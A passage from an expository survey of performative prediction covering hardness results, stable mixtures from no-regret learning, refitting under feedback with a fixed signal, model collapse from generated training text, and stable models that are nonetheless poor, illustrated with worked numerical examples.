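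These theorems describe the worst case. Their proofs construct hard populations to encode another problem, and there is no evidence that loan applicants or drivers respond that way. In the credit simulation, refitting converged even with ρ far above 1. The exponential bound also matters little for a model with only two or three parameters. But if PPAD is as hard as theorists believe, no procedure can quickly find an accurate stable model for every population with a smooth, strongly convex loss and a ρ of, say, 1.1. A guarantee for this range therefore has to assume more about the population or aim for something other than a single stable model, as Farina and Perdomo do with random mixtures of models.

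### Why a stronger penalty may not help

A large enough penalty on the parameters can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can destroy the equilibria worth finding. They give no example, though the convergence theorem suggests how this can happen. When ρ is below 1, there is only one stable model, so a penalty that strong must eliminate any others.

Suppose, for instance, that the average outcome is twice the forecast θ, but never below −1 or above 1. Under squared loss, the stable forecasts are −1, 0 and 1. Refitting from 0.1 gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, where it stays. Adding a penalty of 1.5θ² to the loss divides each best fit by 2.5, so a refit multiplies small forecasts by 0.8 instead of 2. The forecasts −1 and 1 are then no longer stable, and refitting converges to 0 from every starting point, whereas without the penalty it moved away from 0 unless it started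 there.

### Hardness when applicants game a classifier

The PPAD result does not settle the case of a bank whose applicants alter their files. In *strategic classification*, the standard model of that case, the bank publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each type of file, and applicants switch to an accepted type if the gain is worth the cost. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable rule is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PPAD) when the bank's choice also determines what each alteration costs, for example through audits and penalties. When the bank cannot set these costs, the question is open, and they suspect that the problem may be easier.

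More is known about how hard it is to find optimal rules. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding the best rule is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A bank might settle for a rule that it cannot improve by changing its decision on any single type of file. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even such a local optimum is *PLS-hard*. PLS is the class of problems in which step-by-step improvement must eventually stop, but possibly only after exponentially many steps.

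In the construction, each group of creditworthy applicants has a slightly larger group of uncreditworthy imitators. If the bank accepts the creditworthy group's own type of file, the imitators switch to it, and the bank loses more than it gains. The bank can reach the creditworthy group only by accepting a third type of file that this group can switch to and the imitators cannot. But other uncreditworthy people already hold files of that type. Each creditworthy group can switch to either of two such types, so the value of accepting one depends on whether the bank already accepts the other. Working out which types to accept is then equivalent to dividing a network into two parts so that moving any single node would not increase the total weight of the links between the parts, which is known to be PLS-hard.

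### Several learners and chaos

Several institutions often fit models to the same population. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies this case, using the example of hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. In the paper's model, each fund's forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, and the strength of that push is the fund's influence, which Piliouras and Yu compare to its capital. L is the sum of these influences. Exactly one set of models is stable, and it is also optimal.

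Each fund holds a set of weights that add up to 1 and, in every round, shifts them a little towards the features that would have reduced its error, instead of refitting fully. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under mild technical conditions, the weights converge to the stable point if the steps are small enough. But they also prove that, for two features and any fixed step size, the weights become chaotic once L is large enough. Chaotic here means that there are cycles of every length, and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again.

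In their simulation, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7, and a weight p changes in each round to

p / (p + (1 − p) exp(u(p − 0.7))), with u = 20s(1 + L),

where s is the step size. For L = 14 and s = 0.05, starting from 0.2, the formula gives 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34, 0.99, 0.59, 0.88 and 0.33, with no sign of settling. The remedy is caution. Near the stable point, one round multiplies a small error by 1 − 0.21u, so with L = 14 the weights return to 0.7 after a small disturbance if s is below about 0.032.

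A single fund with enough influence also produces chaos, even without competition. The chaos also depends on the funds taking partial steps. If they refitted fully, the new weight would be 0.7 − L(p − 0.7), cut off at 0 and 1, and with L = 14 it would soon alternate between 0 and 1. Full refitting converges only when L is below 1, and here the number of funds matters. Twenty funds with an influence of 0.1 each have a combined L of 2, so they never settle if they all refit at once, although any one of them would converge quickly if the others kept their models fixed. A fund that measured only its own effect on the price would wrongly conclude that refitting was safe.

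## The view that averaging over past models copes with any response

Some populations have no single stable model, and others have one that is hard to find, as Anagnostides and colleagues proved. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the bank choose at random among several models. They prove that a suitable random choice is stable however the population responds, even if the response changes abruptly at a cutoff, and that standard learning algorithms find one. The proof uses online learning theory, which is designed to work even when an opponent chooses the data to make the learner fail.

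### Guessing against an adversary

Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) introduces the subject with a game. In each round, a learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, an adversary chooses a number in the same range, and the learner's loss is the squared difference. The adversary may see the guess before choosing and may remember every earlier round.

No learner can keep the total loss small in this game. The adversary can always name whichever of 0 and 1 is further from the guess, which costs the learner at least ¼ per round. The theory therefore uses a relative measure, *external regret*: the learner's total loss minus that of the best single guess on the same sequence of numbers. If ℓₜ is the loss in round t and x(t) the learner's choice, then after T rounds

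Regret(T) = Σₜ ℓₜ(x(t)) − minₓ Σₜ ℓₜ(x).

An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than T whatever the adversary does. Its average loss per round then approaches or falls below that of the best fixed choice.

This is possible because an adversary who keeps the learner's losses high also keeps the losses of every fixed guess high. Against a learner who stays near ½, the adversary can name 0s and 1s in equal numbers, but then no fixed guess does well. If the adversary names 1 almost every time, a fixed guess of 1 does very well, but the learner soon moves towards 1 too. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, explains that the losses must also be bounded. Otherwise the adversary could make the first loss so much larger than all later ones that the learner could never make up for it.

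The simplest strategy is *follow-the-leader*, which always makes the choice that would have done best so far. With squared loss, that choice is the average of all earlier numbers, and the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

1. Imagine a learner who could add the current number to the average before guessing. This learner does at least as well as the best single guess. To see why, take the best guess for all T rounds and replace it, in the first T − 1 rounds, with the best guess for those rounds alone. That cannot raise the loss, and the same replacement works for T − 2 rounds, and so on.

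2. In round t, the real guess differs from the imaginary one only because it leaves out one number in t. That number moves the average by at most 1/t, so it changes the loss in that round by at most 2/t.

3. The regret is therefore at most 2(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/T), which is no more than 2(1 + ln T).

The argument never assumes that the future resembles the past, only that the average of a long history changes slowly. A sharper bound covers any losses with strong convexity γ and gradients no longer than G. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) derives it for γ = 1, and in general it is

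Regret(T) ≤ (G²/2γ)(1 + ln T).

In the guessing game, G and γ are both 2, so the regret is at most 1 + ln T. This bound is 5.6 after 100 rounds and 7.9 after 1,000.

### From low regret to a stable mixture

A bank that keeps updating its model plays a similar game. In round t it deploys θ(t), the population produces a record z(t) drawn from the distribution D(θ(t)), and the bank incurs the loss ℓ(z(t); θ(t)). The theory already allows for an adversary who reacts to the deployed model, as applicants do.

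A *stable mixture* is a random choice among several models such that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a deterministic no-regret algorithm produces the models θ(1), …, θ(T), then choosing among them with equal probability is stable to within Regret(T)/T. In symbols, for every alternative model θ′,

(1/T) Σₜ Risk(θ(t), D(θ(t))) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ Risk(θ′, D(θ(t))) + Regret(T)/T,

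on average over the random records. The losses must be bounded, but the theorem assumes nothing about D.

To prove it, fix an alternative θ′ and consider how much more the bank loses with θ(t) than it would with θ′. Write Aₜ for this excess on the record z(t) that actually arrived, and Eₜ for its expected value over all records that θ(t) might have produced. The theorem is about the average of the Eₜ, which splits into two terms:

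(1/T) Σₜ Eₜ = (1/T) Σₜ (Eₜ − Aₜ) + (1/T) Σₜ Aₜ.

The second term compares the bank's models with a single alternative on the same records, so it is at most Regret(T)/T by the definition of regret.

The first term reflects chance. The earlier records determine θ(t) before the population produces z(t), so Eₜ − Aₜ averages zero given everything that has happened before. Such a sequence is called a *martingale difference sequence*. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets, where the expected total is zero even if the gambler bases each stake on earlier results.

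The proof never compares the data from one model with the data from another, so it does not need the sensitivity ε that the original convergence theorem requires.

The bound holds on average over many hypothetical runs, but a bank has only one. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo prove a version that holds with high probability but adds an error that shrinks roughly like 1/√T. For strongly convex losses, they prove a faster rate on average and leave open whether a single run can achieve it.

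Using a stable mixture means drawing a model from it separately for each case. In the Wisconsin schools example, the department would draw a model for each pupil, who would respond to that model's forecast. Two pupils with identical records could then get different forecasts. The order of events also matters, because loan applicants who alter their files before the bank draws a model can respond only to the mixture as a whole. The data may then differ from what the bank saw when it deployed the models one at a time.

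### Refitting on all past data

Follow-the-leader is a familiar procedure under another name. A bank that fits each new model to every record it has ever collected is choosing the model that would have done best so far. For strongly convex losses, an equal mixture of its models is therefore stable to within

(G²/2γ)(1 + ln T)/T.

Plain refitting differs because it uses only the latest batch. The school that helped only pupils with a forecast above ½, and so alternated between forecasts of 0 and 1, shows how much this matters. If it starts at 0 but now forecasts the average of all past outcomes (1 for a pupil who drops out, 0 for one who graduates), the sequence is:

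| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.571 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From the third round on, every odd-numbered forecast is exactly ½, and the even-numbered ones approach ½ from above. After 100 rounds the average loss is 0.275, while the best single forecast for the same outcomes, ½, would have averaged 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.025, and the guaranteed bound is 0.056. Plain refitting has a loss of 1 in every round, so an equal mixture of its forecasts is unstable by 0.75 however long it runs.

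In this example the mixture also becomes optimal, because nearly all its forecasts end up close to ½, the forecast with the lowest performative risk. But a model that always forecasts ½ is not stable, because every pupil would then drop out. The mixture is stable because half of its forecasts lie slightly above the cutoff. The guarantee therefore applies to the mixture, not to the last model in the sequence.

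Sometimes the last model converges anyway. In the one-number population with a = 1 and b = −1.5, where plain refitting diverged, refitting on the whole history gives predictions of 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.391 and 0.395, which approach the stable prediction of 0.4. Khorsandi and colleagues also reused old data, but they wanted the models to converge, so they still had to limit the feedback ratio. Farina and Perdomo can drop that limit because they require only the mixture to be stable.

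### Losses without strong convexity

Refitting on all past data can still fail if the loss has no curvature. Orabona gives an example with linear losses on the range from −1 to 1. The first loss slopes gently one way, and later losses slope steeply in alternating directions. The total slope therefore changes sign every round, so follow-the-leader, which minimizes the total past loss, jumps between the ends of the range and each time picks the end where the next loss is highest.

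This can happen without a malicious adversary, as it does in the population from the second section whose outcome is εθ and whose loss is βyθ. With β = 1 and a first model of ½, refitting on all past data gives −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. Each of these models has a loss of ε, while the model 0 would have had a loss of zero on the same data.

Gradient descent avoids the jumps by taking limited steps that shrink over time. With the standard step sizes, it goes from 0.5 to −0.5, 0.21, −0.03 and then 0 in this population, where it stays. In general, its regret on convex losses grows at most in proportion to √T. Farina and Perdomo combine known regret bounds like this one with their theorem to obtain the following guarantees. Here w is the greatest distance between two permitted models, and d is the number of parameters.

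| Loss | Algorithm | Mixture is stable to within |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Refitting on all past data, or gradient descent | (G²/2γ)(1 + ln T)/T |
| Convex | Gradient descent | 1.5Gw/√T |
| Squared or logistic loss without a penalty | Online Newton step | 2(1/α + Gw) d ln T/T |

The last row concerns linear models with two common losses. On a single record, neither loss curves in every direction, so neither is strongly convex without a penalty. But both curve in the direction of their own gradient, by at least α times the gradient's squared length, and the online Newton step can use this curvature. The rates differ enough that, if G²/2γ and Gw are both 1, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes about 760 rounds with a strongly convex loss and 22,500 with one that is only convex.

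Without convexity, there may be no stable mixture. A later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), describes a population whose outcome z always equals the deployed model θ, a number between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is unusual in that it falls as the model gets further from the outcome. Every deployed model matches its own outcome and so has the maximum loss of 1. But on the data from any mixture, at least one of the models 0 and 1 would have a loss of no more than ¾. Every mixture is therefore unstable by at least ¼, whatever algorithm produces it. Neural networks generally have losses that are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem's guarantees do not automatically extend to them.

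### Several learners at once

The same argument works for several institutions that share a population. Farina and Perdomo prove that if each institution runs a no-regret algorithm on its own losses, a random choice among the rounds is stable for all of them, meaning that none could have done better on average by using a single model throughout. The institutions must all use the same randomly chosen round, so if one hedge fund uses its model from round 17, the others must also use theirs from round 17.

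The conditions for earlier convergence guarantees became harder to meet as the number of institutions grew. Narang and colleagues showed in 2023 that refitting converges if the squares of the institutions' feedback ratios add up to less than 1. Twenty institutions with a ratio of 0.25 each fail this condition, because their total is 1.25. The new theorem has no such condition, but its guarantee is weaker, because each institution's models may keep fluctuating. It also does not cover the chaotic hedge funds in Piliouras and Yu's model when the funds' fixed steps are too large to guarantee low regret.

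### Finding a stable mixture in few deployments

Learning from one record per deployment is often impractical. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their later paper therefore asks how many deployments are necessary. For convex losses, they find a mixture that is stable to accuracy η in about

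d log(1/η)

deployments, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. With ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.001, this expression is about 69. Refitting on all past data takes about 10,200 rounds to guarantee the same accuracy when G²/2γ is 1.

The method works by elimination, like the search for a single stable model when ρ is exactly 1, but it uses a gradient estimated from a batch of records instead of a refit. The gradient shows on which side of the deployed model the loss on those data could be lower, and the bank discards the other side. Once the remaining region is small enough, no alternative can improve much on all the deployed models at once, when it is compared with each one on the data gathered under that model.

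That is not yet a stable mixture, because an alternative could still do better on average. But if no alternative does much better than every deployed model, then by the *minimax theorem* from game theory, there is a weighting of those models that leaves no alternative much better on average. The bank computes the weights from data it already has, without deploying more models.

With one parameter, the search is bisection, and the school needs only four deployments to get a good mixture. A forecast of ½ produces outcome 1, so the search moves up. Forecasts of ¾, ⅝ and 9/16 all produce outcome 0, so it moves down each time. The bank's final step would give ½ a weight of 9/17 and 9/16 a weight of 8/17. The mixture's average loss is 0.281, and the best single forecast for its data would have an average loss of 0.249, so the mixture is stable to within 0.032. Refitting on all past data takes 77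 rounds to reach that level of stability.

The search for a single stable model can fail when ρ is above 1, but this method does not need to find one. Even if the final region contains no stable model, as in the school's case, the search still provides what is needed to build a mixture.

A nearly matching lower bound shows that the number of deployments cannot fall much further. For accuracies finer than a constant divided by d, some populations require any algorithm to make at least on the order of

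min{1/η², d log(1/η)}

deployments. Farina and Perdomo prove this by hiding a convex function in the population, so that each deployment reveals only the function's value and slope at one point. The average of any stable mixture then nearly minimises the hidden function, and earlier work had established how many such points a search for the minimum must examine.

The reduction in deployments depends on the model having few parameters. With a million parameters, d log(1/η) is in the millions, while the regret bounds for gradient descent do not contain d. For such a model, the older method needs fewer deployments at moderate accuracies.

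### When a mixture can become a single model

If the response is mild, the bank doesn't have to keep randomising between models. Farina and Perdomo show that when ρ is at most 1, and the smoothness and strong convexity conditions of the original theorem hold, the bank can replace the mixture from their elimination method with its mean. This single model is stable to the same accuracy, provided the bank collects enough records per deployment.

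Greedy deployment becomes very slow as ρ approaches 1, but the new method does not slow down. At ρ = 1, the earlier method of Anagnostides and colleagues required the exact result of each refit, whereas the new method works with finite samples.

The mean of a stable mixture of models need not be stable. Suppose the outcome is always two thirds of the prediction, the loss is half the squared error, and the bank predicts 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The outcomes are then 0 and ⅔, with a mean of ½. The best constant prediction for these outcomes is ½, and its average loss is 1/24, the same as the mixture's, so the mixture is exactly stable. But the mixture's mean prediction is ¾, which produces an outcome of ½, so refitting would move the model from ¾ to ½. The only stable single model predicts 0, and it has no loss.

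The elimination method avoids such cases because its mixtures satisfy a stronger condition. Let S(θ) be the average gradient at θ on the data that θ produces. The condition requires the average of S(θ) · (θ − θ′) over the mixture to be at most η for every alternative θ′. When the loss is convex, this product is at least the improvement from switching to θ′, so the condition implies ordinary stability. In the example with predictions of 0 and 1, the average reaches ¼ at θ′ = 0, so that mixture fails the condition although it is exactly stable.

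### A benchmark that moves with the learner

External regret compares the bank's loss with the loss of every alternative on data that the bank's own models produced. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this measure loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the learner. A learner can keep its regret low by reducing its own loss or, in their words, by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", which means provoking data on which every alternative does badly.

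This can happen without any intent to cheat. An example is the one-number population with a = 1 and b = 1.5, where predictions can range from 0 to 10. A bank that starts at 0 and refits on all past data raises its prediction every round, because the outcome always exceeds it. The 29th model reaches the limit of 10, and the predictions stay there. The outcome is then 16 and the squared error is 36. Every lower prediction would do worse on those data, so the bank's regret per round falls towards zero, as the theorem guarantees. Yet 10 has the highest performative risk of any permitted prediction. If the bank had kept predicting 0, the outcome and the squared error would both have been 1.

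The theorem therefore gives no upper bound on a stable mixture's loss other than the largest loss possible. Comparing the bank's results with those it would have had under another model requires a different measure, policy regret, which *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) describes as the natural benchmark for opponents who adapt strategically. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary with an unlimited memory, so any guarantee of low policy regret must also assume something about the responder.

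## The view that refitting recovers what the model does not influence

Hardt assumes that some part of the outcome, however small, stays the same whatever model the learner deploys. This assumption replaces the usual limit on how strongly people respond. In his example of the video platform, the part that stays the same is each video's quality. Hardt proves that refitting with a suitable penalty ends up ranking videos by quality, even if promotion, which follows the platform's own predictions, affects the outcome many times more than quality does.

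### A small signal under strong feedback

Let h(x) be the prediction that the platform deploys for video x. Hardt assumes that the video's average watch time is then

a·f*(x) + b·h(x),

where f* is the fixed signal, a > 0 is its strength and b is the strength of the feedback. (Values can be negative if the platform measures watch time relative to a typical video.) The platform refits with squared loss plus a penalty λ times the squared prediction, and can choose each video's prediction separately. If m is a video's average watch time under the current model, its new prediction is the value v that minimises (v − m)² + λv². Setting the derivative to zero gives v = m/(1 + λ), so

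h(t+1) = (a f* + b h(t)) / (1 + λ).

How often a video appears in the data affects its weight in the total loss, but not which v is best for it. The mix of videos can therefore change in any way from one model to the next, as long as no kind of video disappears from the data.

Setting h(t+1) equal to h(t) gives the fixed point

a f* / (1 + λ − b),

and each refit multiplies the remaining error by b/(1 + λ). Refitting converges from every starting point if and only if |b| is below 1 + λ, which the platform can always ensure by raising λ.

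Take a = 0.1 and b = 3, so that the feedback is thirty times as strong as the signal. Without a penalty, predictions that start at zero become 0.1, 0.4, 1.3 and then 4 times f*, and keep growing. With λ = 6, each refit reduces the error to 3/7 of its previous size, and the limit is 0.1/(7 − 3) = 0.025 times f*. Suppose video A has quality 1 and video B has quality 2, but the platform starts out predicting 10 for A and 0 for B:

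| Refits so far | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for A | 10 | 1.857 | 0.362 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| Prediction for B | 0 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

From the eighth refit on, the platform ranks the better video first.

The convergence follows from the contraction theorem for mild responses, because the penalty adds curvature and lowers the feedback ratio to |b|/(1 + λ). Convergence does not depend on a, the strength of the signal. Hardt goes further by identifying the limit, which points along f* whenever a is positive.

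The predictions at the limit are inaccurate. A video's watch time is 0.1 + 3 × 0.025 = 0.175 times f*, seven times the prediction, and predicting zero for every video would give a smaller squared error. The only accurate forecast in this example is the stable model without a penalty, a f*/(1 − b), which is −0.05 times f* and ranks the videos backwards. When b is above 1, promoting a video adds more watch time than the platform predicted, so a positive forecast for a good video is always too low, and the platform has to choose between accurate predictions and the right order.

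### What two refits reveal

Subtracting one update from the next gives

h(t+2) − h(t+1) = (b/(1 + λ)) × (h(t+1) − h(t)).

The platform can therefore calculate b from the ratio of two successive changes. For a video of quality 1, with λ = 6 and a first prediction of zero, the next two predictions are 0.0143 and 0.0204. The second change is 3/7 of the first, so b is 7 × 3/7 = 3. The first update then gives the signal, a f* = 7 × 0.0143 − 3 × 0 = 0.1. The platform can now stop refitting and calculate whichever model it wants, including the stable one that plain refitting would never reach.

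Data from a single deployed model would not be enough. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the same kind of linear response and show that if the model always gives the same prediction for the same features, the data cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Adding random variation to the predictions solves this, and so does comparing two models, if the form of the response is known. In Hardt's setting, an even simpler experiment is for the platform to predict zero for every video. Watch time then averages exactly a f*, and one ordinary refit recovers the signal. A large penalty comes close to this, since it keeps all predictions near zero.

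The two-refit calculation requires a linear response. Suppose that promotion changes watch time by 3h, up to a limit of 1 in either direction. If the initial prediction for the video of quality 1 is 10, two refits with λ = 6 give 0.157 and then 0.082. The second change is less than 1% of the first, so the formula gives b as about 0.05, although b is 3 for small predictions. A third refit would reveal the error, because the ratio of the third change to the second is 3/7.

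A learner can also fit other response models. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) fits a response model to data from many deployed models, then computes which model would be optimal under that response. The fit recovers the true response if the assumed form is correct, and otherwise only the closest response of that form. Hardt's theory also covers some nonlinear responses without changes. For example, if the log-odds of a click are a f* + b h, refitting a logistic model follows the same recursion. But if the signal or the feedback changes between refits, the ratio no longer isolates b.

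### Feedback that differs between inputs

Promotion may help some videos more than others. Write s(x) for the fixed part of a video's watch time and b(x) for its own feedback strength. The penalized limit is s(x)/(1 + λ − b(x)), which need not be proportional to s(x). Suppose two videos have fixed parts of 1 and 2, and feedback strengths of 3 and 0. With λ = 3, refitting converges to predictions of 1 and 0.5, which reverses the order of the fixed parts. Any λ above 5 would give the right order, but the platform could not know that without knowing how the feedback varies.

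Without a penalty, the stable predictions are s(x)/(1 − b(x)), or −0.5 and 2, so the first video's prediction has flipped sign. A penalty large enough for convergence prevents such flips, because it makes 1 + λ − b(x) positive for every video, but it does not guarantee the correct ranking.

Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, look for the penalty that gives the best predictions for a population no model has influenced. They study linear models with feedback strengths b between −1 and 1. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance and the same b, setting λ = b recovers the signal exactly, as the fixed-point formula confirms. When b differs between features, the best penalty is roughly the average b, and the remaining error grows with the variance of b. If the response works against the predictions, b is negative and the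 best penalty is also negative, which enlarges the predictions.

A platform that cares only about the ranking can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after every refit instead of using a penalty. Hardt proves that this *normalized* refitting converges to the direction of f* for any positive b that is the same for all inputs, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. If φ is the angle between the predictions and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(a + b). This method doesn't require choosing λ, but it can be slow. For a = 0.1 and b = 3, the factor is about 0.97, which guarantees a hundredfold reduction in tan(φ/2) only after 141 rounds.

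Predictive policing combines normalization with uneven feedback. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer to one of two areas each day, with probabilities proportional to the incidents on record. Residents report some incidents wherever the officer is, and these reports are the fixed part. The officer discovers other incidents, but only in the area he or she patrols. The model assumes that both kinds occur at each area's true crime rate, which is favorable to predictive policing.

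If the force records only discovered incidents and two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the area with the 11% rate. Giving equal weight to reported incidents prevents this, but the patrol shares are still wrong. In two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, the first should get 56.7% of patrols, but the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives it 59.9%. Officers discover more incidents where there is more crime, so the feedback is stronger in the first area and exaggerates the difference. The areas are still ranked correctly, as Hardt's principle would suggest, but the force needed the right proportions. Ensign and colleagues correct the proportions by randomly discarding discovered incidents, more often in the area that gets more patrols.

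### Language models trained on generated text

Developers train language models largely on web text, which increasingly includes the output of earlier models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Many researchers worry about *model collapse*, a progressive loss of quality and diversity when models learn from such text.

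Hardt treats human text as the fixed signal. Let P* be the distribution of the next word in human text, P(t) the current model's distribution, and g the generated share of the new training data. With unlimited data, training reproduces the mixture exactly:

P(t+1) = (1 − g)P* + gP(t).

Each round multiplies the error by g, so any constant share of fresh human text drives the error to zero. At a fresh share of 10%, the error falls a hundredfold in 44 rounds. The fresh share can also shrink over time, as long as the shares sum to infinity. The error vanishes with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of the original error remains with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, because their sum is finite.

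Keeping all the old data makes correction far slower. If every round adds r units of fresh text and g units of generated text to a growing pool, the error after t rounds falls in proportion to t^(−r/(r + g)). With one part fresh text to nine parts generated, halving the error requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand. This slowness matters little if the original pool was accurate.

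Real training sets are finite, so every round also adds sampling error. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analyse what happens when a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted to a growing pool of real and generated samples, without distinguishing between the two. They arrive at the same condition: the estimates converge to the truth if and only if the fresh shares of the pool add up to infinity. The estimated mean converges as fast as possible when less than half of each new batch is generated. Above half, convergence slows, and its rate approaches zero as the generated share approaches one.

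A small fresh share suffices here because the feedback is only moderately strong. A model that samples from its own distribution passes on its errors at their original size (b = 1). *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) also covers stronger feedback. It shows that if a share q of the data comes from a source that no model influences, the feedback ratio ρ only has to be below 1/(1 − q). Without a penalty, a little outside data therefore cannot control strong feedback. A 10% share raises the limit only from 1 to 1.11, and raising it to 4 takes a 75% share.

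Generated text often amplifies the model's tendencies. Developers usually sample at a *temperature* T below 1, which raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, making likely words more likely. Suppose a word has a true probability of 0.6, half of the data is fresh in every round, and T is 0.5. Even with this large, constant share of fresh data, refitting settles at 0.75 instead of 0.6, because sharpening turns 0.75 into 0.9, and the average of 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.75.

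In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) kept a small language model's old training data and added generated text in each generation. The model's loss on unseen books rose about 90 times as fast at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1.

People also choose which outputs to share, and what they see may change their tastes. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove that if the training data consist only of outputs that users picked, an item with a large enough early lead takes over completely. They also prove that mixing in a large enough share of outside data leads to the same equilibrium from every starting point.

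### Whether the signal is the one the designer wants

The theorem also requires that every kind of input stay in the data. A bank breaks this condition if it only learns whether accepted applicants repay. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) construct an example in which every applicant would repay and nobody responds to the model. Increasing the model's only weight raises the scores of one group and lowers the scores of a second group, which makes up 90% of applicants. With complete data, the best permitted weight is zero. But any positive weight makes the bank reject the second group, so the remaining data contain only high-scoring borrowers who repay. The next refit therefore pushes the weight to its maximum, however large that is.

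Even when all the conditions hold, f* is only the part of the recorded outcome that the predictions do not affect. On the video platform, a misleading title that attracts viewers without promotion would count as signal, just as quality does. Police reports are a fixed signal of how often residents report crime, which may differ from how often crime occurs. More refits cannot correct this, because they converge to the same signal.

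In other cases the fixed part is what the designer needs. If a school helps pupils with a high forecast risk of dropping out, it lowers their risk, so b is negative. The fixed part is then each pupil's risk without help, which is the right basis for deciding whom to help. An accurate forecast of what will happen would understate the needs of the pupils who benefit most from help.

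## The view that a stable model may still be a bad one

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue that convergence is the wrong goal, because repeated refitting can settle on a bad model, just as inflation can settle at a needlessly high level. In their main example, the population responds so that refitting reliably converges to the worst model available.

### Converging to the worst model

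In a one-parameter version of the example, deploying θ produces a single data point, z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

This loss meets every condition of the convergence theorem for mild responses. On the data from θ(t), its slope is γθ − βεθ(t), which is zero at

θ(t+1) = (εβ/γ) θ(t) = ρθ(t).

If ρ is below 1, refitting therefore converges to 0, the only stable model. To get the performative risk, substitute z = εθ into the loss:

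PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The bracket is positive when ε is below γ/(2β), which makes 0 the best model, and negative when ε is above γ/(2β), which makes 0 the worst. Refitting is guaranteed to converge for ε up to γ/β, so when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, it is certain to approach the model with the highest performative risk.

Set β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let the model range from −10 to 10. The performative risk is then −0.3θ². (A negative loss is a gain, and adding a constant to the loss would change nothing else.)

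| Refits so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.12 | 4.10 |
| Loss on the previous model's data | – | −32 | −20.5 | −13.1 | −8.4 |
| Loss once deployed | −30 | −19.2 | −12.3 | −7.9 | −5.0 |

As with the biased coin, each refit looks like an improvement on the data at hand but raises the loss once it is deployed.

Refitting does better when the population responds more strongly. At ε = 1.2, each refit multiplies the model by 1.2 until it reaches the edge of the range, where the performative risk is lowest.

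The loss in this example is unusual. With β = γ = 1, it equals ½(θ − z)² − ½z², which is squared error minus a reward for outcomes far from 0. Refitting treats the data as fixed, so the reward doesn't affect the result. Under squared error alone, refitting would follow the same path to 0, and 0 would be the best model. Refitting fails here because the loss depends on the data themselves as well as on how well the model fits them.

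Plain squared error can also lead to a bad stable model if the forecast affects how much outcomes vary. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the average outcome is fixed, say at 10, but the standard deviation is ε times the forecast. Refitting reaches the stable forecast of 10 in one step. With ε = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, that forecast has a performative risk of 50, while a forecast of 5 has a risk of 25. They also describe a self-fulfilling case in which the outcome's mean and standard deviation both equal the forecast. Every forecast is then stable, so refitting leaves the starting forecast unchanged, although only a forecast of zero is optimal.

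### Why a small distance can mean a large loss

These examples don't contradict the bound that keeps stable and optimal models within 2Lε/γ of each other. In the first example, L is 10 (β times the largest permitted parameter), so the bound is 16. Every permitted model is within 10 of the stable one, so the bound rules none out. It becomes uninformative once ε exceeds γ/(2β), which is also when the stable model becomes the worst.

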